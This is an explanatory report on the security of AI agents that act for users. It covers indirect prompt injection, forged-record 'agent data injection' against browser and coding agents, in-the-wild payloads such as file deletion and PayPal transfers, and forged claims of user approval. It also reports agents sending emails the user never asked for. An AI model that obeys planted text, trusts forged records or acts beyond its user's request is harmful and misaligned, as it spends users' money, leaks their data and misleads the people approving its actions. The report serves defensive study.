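# Security risks of AI agents that act for users and deal with hostile parties

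## What changes when an AI system can act for its user

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that runs in a loop with tools so that it can take actions as well as write replies. The tools may let it read a mailbox, operate a web browser, execute code or pay a shop. The term has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI laboratories, uses a working description of an agent as a system that pursues a goal for its user with external tools. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an earlier OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats being agentic as a matter of degree. In that paper, a system is more agentic the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the better it copes with the unexpected, and the less supervision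 it needs.

An agent acts with its user's permissions. It can read her mail because she has connected her mail account, and it can pay because she has given it a card. Anyone who can influence the agent's choices can therefore affect her mail and her money without learning a password. Agent security is largely the study of how outsiders gain that influence, how it can harm the user, and how far engineers can limit it.

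Suppose a user asks her agent to clear her inbox and buy a replacement kettle for under 40 pounds. Most of the problems in the field can arise even during these simple tasks.

### The agent loop

The agent carries out the errand in a cycle:

1. The user makes her request.
2. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles the context. The context is all the text the model sees when it chooses its next step: the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool, the user's request, and whatever earlier steps have brought in.
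3. The model produces an output. This may be a reply to the user, or it may be a tool call, a structured request to do something, for example to list the unread messages.
4. The harness executes the tool call with the user's credentials. The mail service checks the login, finds it valid and returns the messages.
5. The harness adds the result to the context.
6. The model chooses again, with the messages now in its context. It may open one, archive another, or turn to the kettle and search a shop. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final reply or someone stops it.

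The model only writes text, and the harness carries out actions such as sending emails and making payments. For that reason, the Frontier Model Forum regards the harness as a natural place for checks and logs. When the harness returns an email or a search result, that text enters the same context as the user's own words, and a language model cannot reliably distinguish text it should obey from text it should only take into account. A prompt injection is an attack that uses such outside text to make the agent act against the user's intent. A message that the agent opened while clearing the inbox may still be in the context twenty steps later, when the agent is choosing a kettle to buy and has a card to pay with. If the agent keeps a memory between sessions, the message may last even longer.

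A chatbot without tools only writes replies, so if it misreads a message, the user has a chance to notice the mistake before acting on it. An agent that misreads the same message may have deleted it, answered it, or paid the attached invoice before the user notices. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead, and the user finds out too late to get a refund.

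The more authority a user gives an agent, the more can go wrong before anyone checks. *SoK*, a survey of the security of agents in commerce (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes four levels of autonomy in financial work. At Level 0, the agent only advises. At Level 1, it carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions. At Level 2, it handles a broad range of transactions under a general policy, with periodic review. At Level 3, people set only the goals and constraints. According to the survey, new kinds of risk appear at Levels 2 and 3.

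Their scale is for money, but it can be extended to the whole delegation, meaning everything the user has authorised the agent to do in this errand, whether she stated it or only implied it. The kettle has a price ceiling and a plain description, so buying it is close to Level 1. "Clear my inbox" is a wider delegation, even though it sounds harmless, because it has no ceiling. The user has not said which messages may go, whether the agent may answer any of them, or whether unsubscribing from a list counts as clearing.

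### Who can write to the agent

To do the errand the agent must read a good deal that the user did not write.

| What the agent reads | Who can write it | What the agent can do as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Emails and attachments | Anyone who has the user's address | Delete, archive, reply, forward, follow a link |
| Product pages | Sellers and the marketplace | Choose a kettle, place an order, enter a card and a home address |
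| Product reviews | Customers, and people who pose as customers | Prefer one kettle or seller to another |
| Messages from a seller or a seller's agent | The seller, or whoever controls that agent | Accept a price, reveal the user's budget |
| Saved notes and preferences | The user, and anyone whose text the agent has stored | Repeat an earlier choice in a later task |

Only the user and the developer are entitled to direct the agent. Everything else in the table is untrusted content, which means text or images that someone else could have created. Most of it is harmless, but even an email from the user's sister is untrusted, because the agent cannot be sure that she sent it.

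The user is the person for whom the agent acts. Shavit and colleagues distinguish the model developer, who builds the model, from the system deployer, who builds and operates the product around it. One company often does both, so this report uses "developer" for both roles unless the difference matters. A counterparty is any person, business or agent with its own aims that the user's agent deals with. An attacker is anyone who tries to use the agent's permissions against the user. The kettle seller is a counterparty when he asks a high price, but he becomes an attacker if he plants text in his listing to extract the user's card number.

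### Error, manipulation and bad bargains

An agent can make mistakes even when no adversary is involved. It might mistake a letter from the landlord for a newsletter and delete it, or order a stovetop kettle for a user who has no stove. How often this happens depends on the agent's reliability, which covers how consistently, robustly and predictably it performs and how limited the harm is when it fails.

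Manipulation by an outsider is a different kind of problem, because someone with no authority over the user's affairs gets the agent to use the user's authority. The Frontier Model Forum describes the standard case, in which an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions, and the user's email agent gathers sensitive messages from the inbox and forwards them to the attacker. False information can have the same effect as an instruction. For example, an attacker might forge the sender's name on a request that the agent would rightly grant to the real person.

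An agent can also make a bad bargain with a self-interested counterparty. For example, a seller asks 39 pounds for a kettle that costs 25 elsewhere and mentions that it is the last one in stock, and the agent pays. The agent has kept within its spending limit, nobody has broken into anything, and the seller may have done nothing unlawful. The user is still 14 pounds worse off because the seller bargained better.

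Shavit and colleagues divide the risks into failures, where the agent does its task badly or harmfully; vulnerabilities, which let an attacker co-opt or undermine the agent; and abuses, where someone uses an agent to do harm. Abuse is a separate subject because the user is then the wrongdoer. The scheme has no separate category for a bad bargain, which would presumably count as a failure even though a counterparty caused it and profited from it.

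The boundaries are not always sharp. A seller who writes his own five-star reviews has gone beyond hard bargaining, but he has not given the agent any instructions. A charge of 39 pounds for a poor kettle looks the same on the user's bank statement whether the agent misread the listing, obeyed hidden text or gave in too early. To find out which, someone would need a record of what was in the agent's context when it placed the order.

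### The confused deputy

Manipulation of this sort is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, recorded statistics about its use in a file in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to that directory. The billing records were in the same directory. Anyone who ran the compiler could also name a file for debugging output, and one day a user gave the name of the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

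Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the engineers' licence and the rights of whoever ran it, and no way to specify which to use for a given file. A confused deputy is a program induced to use its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

The agent is in the same position as the compiler. The user's mailbox and card correspond to the protected directory, and the sender of an email corresponds to the Tymshare customer who knew a file name. The sender has no right to read the user's other mail, but the agent does. If text in the sender's email leads the agent to forward a bank statement, the mail service will confirm that the agent is allowed to send mail and then send the statement. It does not check whether a stranger's text prompted the request.

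Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could reject the billing file's name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and new ones would keep appearing. The engineers added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. At one point the rule for opening a file contained fourteen logical operators. Protecting the inbox with a list of forbidden acts is difficult for the same reason, because a ban on forwarding bank statements doesn't cover the passport scan or the letter from the doctor.

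Hardy's answer was a token that both identifies a file and confers the right to write to it. A customer who wants output in a certain file must therefore hand over a right he already holds. Hardy called the token a capability, a term from operating-system design that is unrelated to the capabilities of an AI model. For the errand, the equivalent tokens would let the agent archive messages but not send any, and make a single payment of at most 40 pounds.

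The agent is harder to protect than the compiler was. At Tymshare the customer could supply only a file name, in a slot meant for file names, whereas an email sender can supply any text and the model decides how to interpret it. The customer had to run the compiler himself, but the agent will fetch the sender's message as part of its normal work. Hardy's remedy also assumes that somebody knows which rights a job requires, and for a job like "clear my inbox" the user may not know until the agent is halfway through.

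The confused deputy problem also doesn't explain everything that can go wrong with the errand. The agent can make an honest error without any outsider being involved. A seller who gets 39 pounds for a cheap kettle hasn't borrowed any authority he lacked, because he may set his own price and the user authorised the agent to spend that much. Tighter permissions would cap her loss, but they would not get her a better price.

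### How many people have handed over access

Survey figures on agents vary widely because pollsters define the term differently. Chatbot use provides a firmer baseline. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on an independent survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, put chatbot use at 49% and daily use at 24%.

*40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 7,675 US adults, in which 8% used agentic AI and 40% would let an agent take on at least one everyday task. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey of 2,026 US adults, in which 68% used an agent at least once a week for a personal task. The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents* dates that second survey to October 2026. Use cannot plausibly have grown from 8% to 68% in four months. The 68% figure also exceeds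 the share of adults who Pew found had used a chatbot at all in February, so many respondents probably counted any AI assistant as an agent.

Each survey has a commercial sponsor. Channel V Media, the public relations firm behind the 8%, sells companies help with how AI systems describe them, and Rijo points out that the firm did not disclose in its release how it defined agents to respondents. SEON, the firm behind the 68%, sells fraud prevention to businesses that may worry about agents.

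Usage records avoid the problem of definition, but these cover only one company's product. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) summarises a study by OpenAI and researchers at Columbia, Duke and the University of Pennsylvania of Codex, OpenAI's platform for coding and other delegated work. Among people on consumer plans who had been active on ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, fewer than 1% used Codex. At outside organisations the share was around 17%, up from almost nothing in August 2025. OpenAI sells Codex, so it has no reason to understate its use. People can use other agents, so the true consumer figure must be higher, but the data are far more consistent with 8% than with 68%.

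The most detailed numbers on access come from Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* quotes the firm's 2026 consumer report, according to which people had given agents access to email (36%), web browsers (33%), messaging apps (31%), cloud storage (29%), calendars (27%), health apps (23%) and financial accounts (20%). The quoted passage does not give the base for these percentages. If only about 8% of adults use agents, the figures can hardly be shares of the whole population and are more plausibly shares of agent users. Menlo also has a stake in the matter. Its report on business spending, *2026* (2026), appears beneath a banner that congratulates Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on its stock-market flotation "from your partners". The ranking, with email first and financial accounts last, is probably more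 reliable than the percentages themselves.

Other surveys also find people wary about money. In SEON's survey, as Bacudo reports, 50% were uncomfortable with an agent using their card even for a purchase they had asked for, and 15% would share financial information with one. *The Money Prompt*, from PYMNTS Intelligence, a data and analytics firm that covers the payments industry, draws on 31,447 responses over thirteen monthly waves. In it, interest in letting AI manage money directly fell from 20% in the autumn of 2025 to 16% in July to September 2026, even as more consumers connected assistants to their bank and card accounts to get advice. Caution about letting agents spend money protects people less than they may think, because they hand over their inbox more readily, and that is where their bank writes to them and most websites send password reset links.

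## Hidden instructions and forged facts in what the agent reads

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the model. In an indirect one, the attacker leaves them in text that an agent will read, and an ordinary request from the user sets off the attack.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*, arguing that a model that retrieves outside text and can call other programs lets an attacker affect users remotely. They demonstrated attacks on test applications they had built and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) points out that they ran most of their experiments by hand on their own test systems. Their paper therefore showed that the attack was possible, but not how often it would work.

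### From planting to action

The attacker starts by finding a place he can write to and that an agent is likely to read, such as an email, a shared document, a product description or a customer review. On a web page, he may also hide the text from people, since an agent that works from the page's source reads even passages that the browser never displays or displays in white on a white background. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 analysis by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the most common method was plain visible text, at 37.8% of detections. Some of it was in page footers, where few people look.

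Then the user makes her request, and the harness fetches the page. The content that reaches the model depends on how the harness prepares the page. Some browser agents strip out the formatting and anything invisible, and give the model a compact list of the remaining text and buttons. This step would remove hidden text but keep customer reviews, because the user may well want the agent to read them.

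The model now chooses its next step with the planted text in its context. Attackers usually write the text to resemble something the model should obey. Unit 42 classed 85.2% of the persuasion techniques it detected as social engineering, such as text posing as a security update, a compliance test or a message from an administrator. If the model treats the text as a request, it produces a correctly formed tool call, and the harness executes it with the user's credentials, much as Hardy's operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing file.

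The resulting action may be small and easy to miss. *MobileProbe* (2026), a study of agents that operate phone apps, describes a user who asks her agent to confirm a meeting by email. An attacker has planted a passage in the email with a new phone number for the sender and a request for a text message as well. When the attack succeeds, the agent sends the email and also texts the meeting time to the attacker. In another case, the user wants one set of temporary tattoos and tells the agent to stop at the payment page. A promotional message in the product description leads the agent to put two sets in the order. In both cases the agent does most of what it was asked to do, so the user has little reason to check for problems.

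### Why databases have a boundary and language models do not

Programmers faced a similar problem with databases and found a reliable remedy. Suppose a shop's website pastes whatever a customer types into the search box directly into a command in SQL, the language most databases use. In an attack called SQL injection, the customer types punctuation that ends the search term early, so the database treats what follows as part of the command.

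The remedy is to send the command and the search term separately. The database first works out the structure of the command, leaving a blank for the search term, and then fills in the blank. Nothing the customer types can then change the command. If he types something malicious, the database treats it only as text to search for.

A language model has no such blank. The harness can label outside content, and developers can train models to give labeled text less weight. Either measure may make the model less likely to obey a planted instruction. But the model still receives the user's request and the seller's listing as one sequence of text, and it computes its next output from the whole sequence. No separate component determines beforehand what the command is. *LLM agents security duality*, a survey by Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), uses the term "instruction boundary collapse" for the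 failure in which an agent misreads outside content as a directive. Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is not the kind of problem one solves and moves on from.

A perfect boundary would also block useful work, because users often want their agents to act on what they read. A user may ask her agent to follow a recipe, or to do whatever her accountant asks in an email. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that dealings with third parties involve instructions by design, so a defence that removed them all would break the work it was meant to protect. Unit 42's article is an unintended example. Because it describes malicious prompts, it opens with an instruction to AI agents not to follow them. An agent should presumably obey that instruction,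 even though it is untrusted content like the rest of the page.

### Forging the facts instead of giving orders

An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (July 2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues describe attacks in which the agent keeps to the user's task but relies on forged facts to carry it out. They call this agent data injection and treat it as a second form of indirect prompt injection.

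The attack works because a single record often mixes trusted and untrusted data. When an agent opens an email, the mail service supplies the sender's address, while the sender writes the subject and body. The harness passes all of this to the model as one block of text, with punctuation such as braces and quotation marks separating the fields. An attacker can write a body that imitates the end of one email and the start of another, and name anyone as the second email's sender, such as the user's landlord. The mail tool still treats everything the attacker wrote as the body of one email, but the model may interpret it as two emails, the second from the landlord.

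Choi and colleagues express the difference in a short formalism. Let I be the instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text. In either kind of attack, he can add A only to U. The attack succeeds when the model's output is almost the same as if A had been somewhere else:

- Planted instruction: model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U)
- Forged fact: model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)

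The agent treats a hidden instruction as a command from the user or developer. A forged fact leaves the original command unchanged, but the agent treats it as information from the mail service, the browser or the harness. A defence that looks for smuggled commands misses forged facts because they contain none. Llama Prompt Guard 2, an openly available filter from Meta, missed all 108 forgeries in one set of tests.

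Ordinary programs have a standard protection against forged punctuation. The mail tool can mark every quotation mark in the body as literal, so a program that reads the record by fixed rules won't mistake one for the end of the field. A language model instead estimates the structure of a record from the text as a whole, so it may treat something that merely resembles a field boundary as a real one. Choi and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with several substitutes for the real punctuation, some of which looked nothing like it. A conventional program would have read them all as ordinary text, but between 35.8% and 43.3% of the attempts succeeded. Across all six models they tested, the completeness of the forgery mattered more than the choice of punctuation. A complete fake record succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of attempts, depending on the model, while loose fake fields succeeded in only 11.8%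 to 20.0%.

An email whose body falsely states "this is your landlord" is a simpler kind of deception. The model can correctly read the true sender in the sender field and still wrongly accept the claim. Better separation of fields would therefore not protect against false claims of authority.

### Three demonstrations on real products

Choi and colleagues tested the attack on browser and coding agents that people already use. On a test shopping site, they got three agents to make an unintended purchase: Anthropic's Claude in Chrome; Antigravity, Google's coding agent, which can also browse; and the open-source Nanobrowser. These agents number each item on a page and keep a private list of which number belongs to which button. The model clicks an item by giving its number. The attacker posted a review containing a fake entry for a "Read More" button, with the number of the real "Buy Now"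 button. When the user asked for a summary of the reviews, the model chose "Read More" to see the rest, and the agent clicked "Buy Now".

The attacker could work out the number in advance because all three products numbered items in a predictable ascending order. The same attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, which gives each item a random identifier. Claude in Chrome asked the user for permission first, but its message mentioned only a click on the site, not which button or why, so a careful user would have had no grounds to refuse.

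The forged maintainer comment appeared on GitHub, where programmers share code and discuss bugs. A sensible user who hits an error will tell her agent to apply only fixes suggested by a maintainer, one of the people in charge of the project. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI generally followed this instruction and refused commands from strangers. But when the attacker's comment included a fake second comment under a maintainer's name, the agents attributed the suggestion to the maintainer and ran the attacker's command on the user's computer.

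These coding agents also ask for approval before running a command. Claude Code's request described the attacker's software as something the maintainer had suggested. The agent had based that description on the forged record, so it gave the same false information to the only person who could have stopped the command.

In the attack that used a forged check result, the attacker proposed a change to a project's code, and the user asked the agent to review it and merge it if it looked good. Normally the agent would read the description, fetch the code and then decide. The attacker's description imitated the fetch with a fake tool call and a fake result that showed a harmless edit. All three coding agents treated the fetch as already done, reviewed the harmless edit and moved to merge the real change, which contained malicious code. A developer who opened the change on GitHub would have caught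 the attack, but she would have been doing the review she had assigned to the agent.

### How often the forgeries worked

The product demonstrations show that each attack can work, but not how often it succeeds against each product. Choi and colleagues measured success rates for six models, using 157 short questions about records that contained a forgery. The models had to say, for example, who wrote the first comment on a page or which number belonged to the submit button. Their attack success rate is the share of cases in which the model gave the attacker's answer.

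| Model | Success on structured records such as emails | Success on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

Part of the difference between the columns comes from the set-up. Real browser agents don't mark punctuation in page text as literal, so in the web tests the attacker could copy the true format exactly. With imperfect copies, the attack's success rate on GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to between 20% and 53.3%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro resisted better than smaller models from the same families, but still gave the attacker's answer about a third of the time.

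A wrong action does more harm than a wrong answer, so tests that give the agent tools are more informative. Choi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, with no added defence, on AgentDojo, a set of simulated offices, bank accounts and travel bookings in which an agent must complete tasks while attackers interfere. Forged facts succeeded in 49.1% of 108 attacks, while planted instructions succeeded in 0.2% of 935. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the 935 attacks came with the existing benchmark, and developers have had time to train against attacks of that type. Still, it is good evidence that training a model to resist planted instructions doesn't teach it to distinguish a real sender from an invented one.

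An attacker needs to know how the agent formats its data. He can find the format in the code of an open-source tool, or by inspecting a closed product that runs on his own machine. When the format exists only on the developer's servers, he has to get the model to reveal it, which may fail. Choi told The Hacker News, a security news site, that his team had done this with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He said that all three companies had confirmed the attack was valid, and that nobody had told him of a fix, shipped or planned.

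The Hacker News knew of no public report of agent data injection outside the laboratory, but Unit 42 had described something close to it in March. A scam page contained text meant to get its advertisement past an automated checker. The text was designed to close the record around it and add a new field marking the advertisement as approved. The page also contained many direct orders to the checker, so it is not a pure case of data injection, but it was evidently a real attempt to forge a fact.

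### What researchers have found on the live web

Unit 42 published its findings in March 2026. In April, Google described its broad scan of the public web in a post on its security blog. The same week, the security company Forcepoint published *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a list of cases from the public web by its researcher Sewani.

| Search | How it collected cases | What share was malicious | Did it show a victim? |
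|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Searched a public archive of web pages for known phrases, sorted the hits with its Gemini model, then checked by hand | No share given; malicious cases rose 32% from November 2025 to February 2026 | No |
| Sewani | Hunted through public sites for four trigger phrases | No share can be calculated, because the list has ten cases and no total | No |
| Unit 42 | Classified detections from its own security telemetry by apparent aim | No overall share; 14.2% aimed to destroy data and 9.5% to get past AI moderation | No |

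Google scanned Common Crawl, a web archive that adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month, for prompt injections. Most of the initial matches were research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection, so the scan needed two more rounds of sorting. Many of the genuine cases were pranks, such as invisible text telling AI assistants to change their tone of voice. Other site owners wanted assistants to add context to a summary, recommend their business over its rivals, or leave the site alone. One tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading.

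The malicious group consisted of attempts to steal data and attempts to delete files. Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and the example it showed was a site owner's experiment. It did not see significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. The commands to delete files could have done serious damage, but Google thought an agent was unlikely to run them. The 32% rise is a relative figure with no underlying count, so it shows that the problem grew but not how large it is.

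Unit 42's figures seem more alarming, partly because of how it rates severity. It could rarely see whether an attack had worked, so it rated each one by the attacker's apparent aim. An instruction to delete an agent's database therefore counts as critical even if no agent has ever obeyed it. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was only to make an AI system produce irrelevant output.

The scam page with the forged approval is the most serious case in Unit 42's collection. It advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments, and it contained 24 attempts to get an AI checker to accept the advertisement. Its author had labelled the attempts layer by layer in the code, which suggests methodical work. However, Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack getting past a checker in actual use.

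Sewani's ten cases vary just as widely. One page contains an instruction to write a poem about corn, and another contains an instruction to credit the site's author and mention his consulting services. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes several of the ten as fairly innocuous and three as more obviously malicious: a command to delete files, a demand for a secret key, and instructions to send 5,000 dollars through PayPal. The demand for a key may be part of a puzzle rather than an attack, because it comes with an instruction not to reveal "the flag", a term that hacking contests use for the hidden prize.

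The exact amount and link in the PayPal case show what the page's author wanted an agent to do, but not that an agent with a payment account ever visited the page or paid. Sewani treats these details as signs that the attack was ready for use. His conclusion that in every case "a real-world action executes" goes beyond his evidence, which is text found on web pages. The same PayPal page also appears in Unit 42's list, so adding the two collections would count it twice. Forcepoint and Palo Alto Networks both sell protection against these attacks, and each article ends by recommending the company's products.

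Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the open web as slowly filling up with traps for AI agents. That is a fair description of attempts, but a loss occurs only if an agent visits the page, the planted text remains after the harness processes the page, the model acts on it, and the agent has a tool and a permission that can do damage. The searches could observe only the planted text. To establish a loss, someone would need the agent's record of what it read and did, along with evidence of the missing money or data.

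The lack of known victims is only weak reassurance because the searches covered a limited part of what agents read. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login, so Google's scan missed most social media. Common Crawl can also miss servers that no other page links to, which is why *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), an academic study, added 3,346 snapshots from two services that scan the internet for connected machines. None of these methods can find an email sent to one person. An attacker who wants a particular user's bank statements would have no reason to put his text on a public page, where a researcher might find it, when he could email it to her.

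## Requests that look legitimate but rest on false claims

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that attacks on agents will increasingly be ordinary requests with a false premise. In their example, an email asks an agent to process a travel refund and falsely says that the head of department has approved it. The false claim is the only thing wrong with the email, which contains no hidden text or fake tool output. People pass on approvals by email every day, and an agent that handles expenses should pay a refund that the department head really has approved.

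A filter that looks for hidden commands will find little in such a message. A system could isolate untrusted content so that nothing in an email affects what the agent does. This would stop the fraud, but the agent would also ignore every genuine approval. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian therefore want agents to judge whether a request fits its situation, and they use a theory of privacy to explain what that involves.

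### The five parameters of contextual integrity

The theory of contextual integrity, set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004), ties privacy to the norms of particular settings. A patient's symptoms may properly pass from her doctor to a specialist, but not to her employer. Privacy in this sense means that information flows appropriately, not that it stays secret. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, lists five things that a complete norm must specify: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information may pass, such as consent, a promise of confidence, a legal duty or a sale. She cites a US health rule that lets a healthcare provider (sender) give a patient (recipient) the psychotherapy notes (type) about that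 patient (subject) only if the psychiatrist approves first (transmission principle).

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the scheme from passing on information to any action an agent takes at someone's request. Suppose an agent clearing a user's inbox opens a message from her landlord's office. According to the message, the office needs her last three bank statements to renew the lease, and she agreed on the phone on Monday that her assistant would send them.

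| Parameter | What the agent must work out | In this email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who is making the request | Apparently the landlord's office, though anyone could sign with that name |
| Receiver | Who will get the result | Whoever reads mail at the reply address |
| Subject | Whose information or interests are at stake | The user, and anyone who appears in her statements, such as a sister who lends her money |
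| Information type | What the agent would disclose or do | Email three bank statements |
| Transmission principle | What permits it | Consent that the user supposedly gave on the phone |

An attacker has to falsify only the parameter that the decision depends on, which here is whether the phone call took place. The agent should probably send the statements if it did. Otherwise, sending them would be wrong even if the first four rows are accurate, because "clear my inbox" does not cover handing out bank statements.

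Getting all five right is not enough either. Nissenbaum holds that people should also judge a norm by the interests it affects, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. For an agent, this means deciding whether the action would serve the user and be fair to others. An attacker can target that judgement without faking any permission, for example by writing that an important client has been waiting since Monday and may go elsewhere unless someone confirms a meeting.

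### Emails that differ by one clause

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of business emails to test existing defences. The emails in each pair had the same body except for one clause. In one version, the sender claimed authority, for example by saying that company policy had already cleared the recipient's email assistant to send acknowledgements. In the other, the sender only remarked that an automated reply would be fine.

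They first gave the emails to two filters from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, and measured each filter's AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59, so neither was much use. Someone could probably train a filter to recognise clauses that claim authority, since their wording does differ. But it would also flag true claims, because the wording of an email doesn't show whether the sender is lying.

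The next test added the user's request, which was either restrictive, asking the agent only to read (for instance, to summarise what was pending), or permissive, asking it to reply as well. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested both kinds of request on Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model from Meta, and on SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama with extra training to resist prompt injection. An agent that respected the user's request would never send an email under the restrictive request and would nearly always send one under the permissive request.

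| Model | Restrictive, no claim of authority | Restrictive, claim of authority | Permissive, no claim of authority | Permissive, claim of authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The false claim raised the sending rate by only about four points for Llama and three for SecAlign. Even without it, both models sent a great many emails that the user had not asked for. The table is therefore better evidence that these models ignore the limits of a request than that false claims can fool them. The agent's standing instructions were to send mail directly whenever appropriate, without asking the user first, which presumably raised the rates.

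SecAlign, the safety-trained model, did worse than Llama, the model it came from. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign's training may have taught it to ignore recognisable attack patterns, or may have assumed a simpler threat in which the agent should take no outside action. In another test, they gave both models 4,300 injections written by people for a public contest and asked for a summary with a warning about anything suspicious. Neither model sent an email. Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%, so a user relying on SecAlign would not have been warned about nearly half.

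Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, handled the same kind of email well. It replied in only one of 150 sampled scenarios with the restrictive request (0.67%), so a bare claim of approval evidently does not fool every agent.

### A forged message from the user

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then let an attacker adapt. A second copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the target's standing instructions and wrote emails meant to make the target reply without permission. After each failure, another model assessed how close the attempt had come and suggested changes. The attacker had three independent runs per scenario, with up to 15 emails per run. It succeeded in 96.7% of the 150 scenarios.

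Its most common method was to invent an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email thread. In one scenario, the user had asked only for a summary of messages about staff training. The original email claimed that a colleague in compliance had cleared the agent to confirm attendance, and the agent warned the user that she had given it no such instruction. After three rewrites, the email included an invented message in which the user told the sender that such confirmations went out automatically. The agent told the user that she had said this, and sent the confirmation.

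Quoted messages are ordinary text that anyone can type, and genuine email threads are full of them. The attacker therefore did not need to imitate a hidden data format, whereas the forgeries of Choi and colleagues imitated one.

The 96.7% success rate includes every scenario in which at least one of up to 45 emails worked, and a real target might notice so many attempts. But the attacker's first email succeeded in 61.4% of cases. The attacker's instructions recommended forged quotations from the start, so forgery probably accounts for more of the rise than repeated revision does. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, succeeding in 92.6% of cases against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4.

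The target's only tool was for sending email, so it could not search the user's sent folder for the message she had supposedly written. The experiment shows how easily a forged quotation persuades an agent that cannot check it.

In a variant of the test, the attacker was not allowed to claim that the user had given permission and had to argue from consequences instead, for example that a delay would harm the user. This rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded in 79.0% of cases on GPT-5.2, even though that agent's instructions told it to check with the user when in doubt. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat this number as a qualitative finding because the attacker sometimes broke the rules and falsely claimed permission.

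False claims of authority have also worked on a commercial product. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. They disguised it as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and wrote that the assistant had full authorisation to retrieve employee records and submit them to a "compliance" system. The attack worked half the time in testing. The email also contained plain instructions, so the false claim alone does not explain its success.

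### How far the user's permission extends

An agent can recognise a false claim of permission only if it knows what the user permitted, and users are seldom precise about that. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 conversations in which a user lets her agent handle one kind of request from a colleague, who then asks for something else. In some runs the agent first handled one to ten permitted requests from the colleague, and in others the new request came straight away.

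A separate set of 100 scenarios put two requests in one email thread. In one scenario, a company's chief lawyer has let her agent update case records when her paralegals ask. A paralegal asks for an update and, in the same message, asks the agent to tell an outside law firm that the company accepts a contract clause. Nobody is lying, but the lawyer has not approved the acceptance, so the agent should update the record and leave the acceptance to her. In half the runs, the user had also said explicitly that outside communication needed her approval.

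| Model | Did something else for the colleague, no history | Same, after earlier proper requests | Acted on the second request, no stated limit | Same, with a stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% | 34% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | not tested | not tested | 65% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% | not tested | not tested |

A history of proper requests helped, and the agents still carried out more than 90% of the requests they should have accepted. However, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that an adversary who shapes the early exchanges could use them to expand what the agent treats as permitted.

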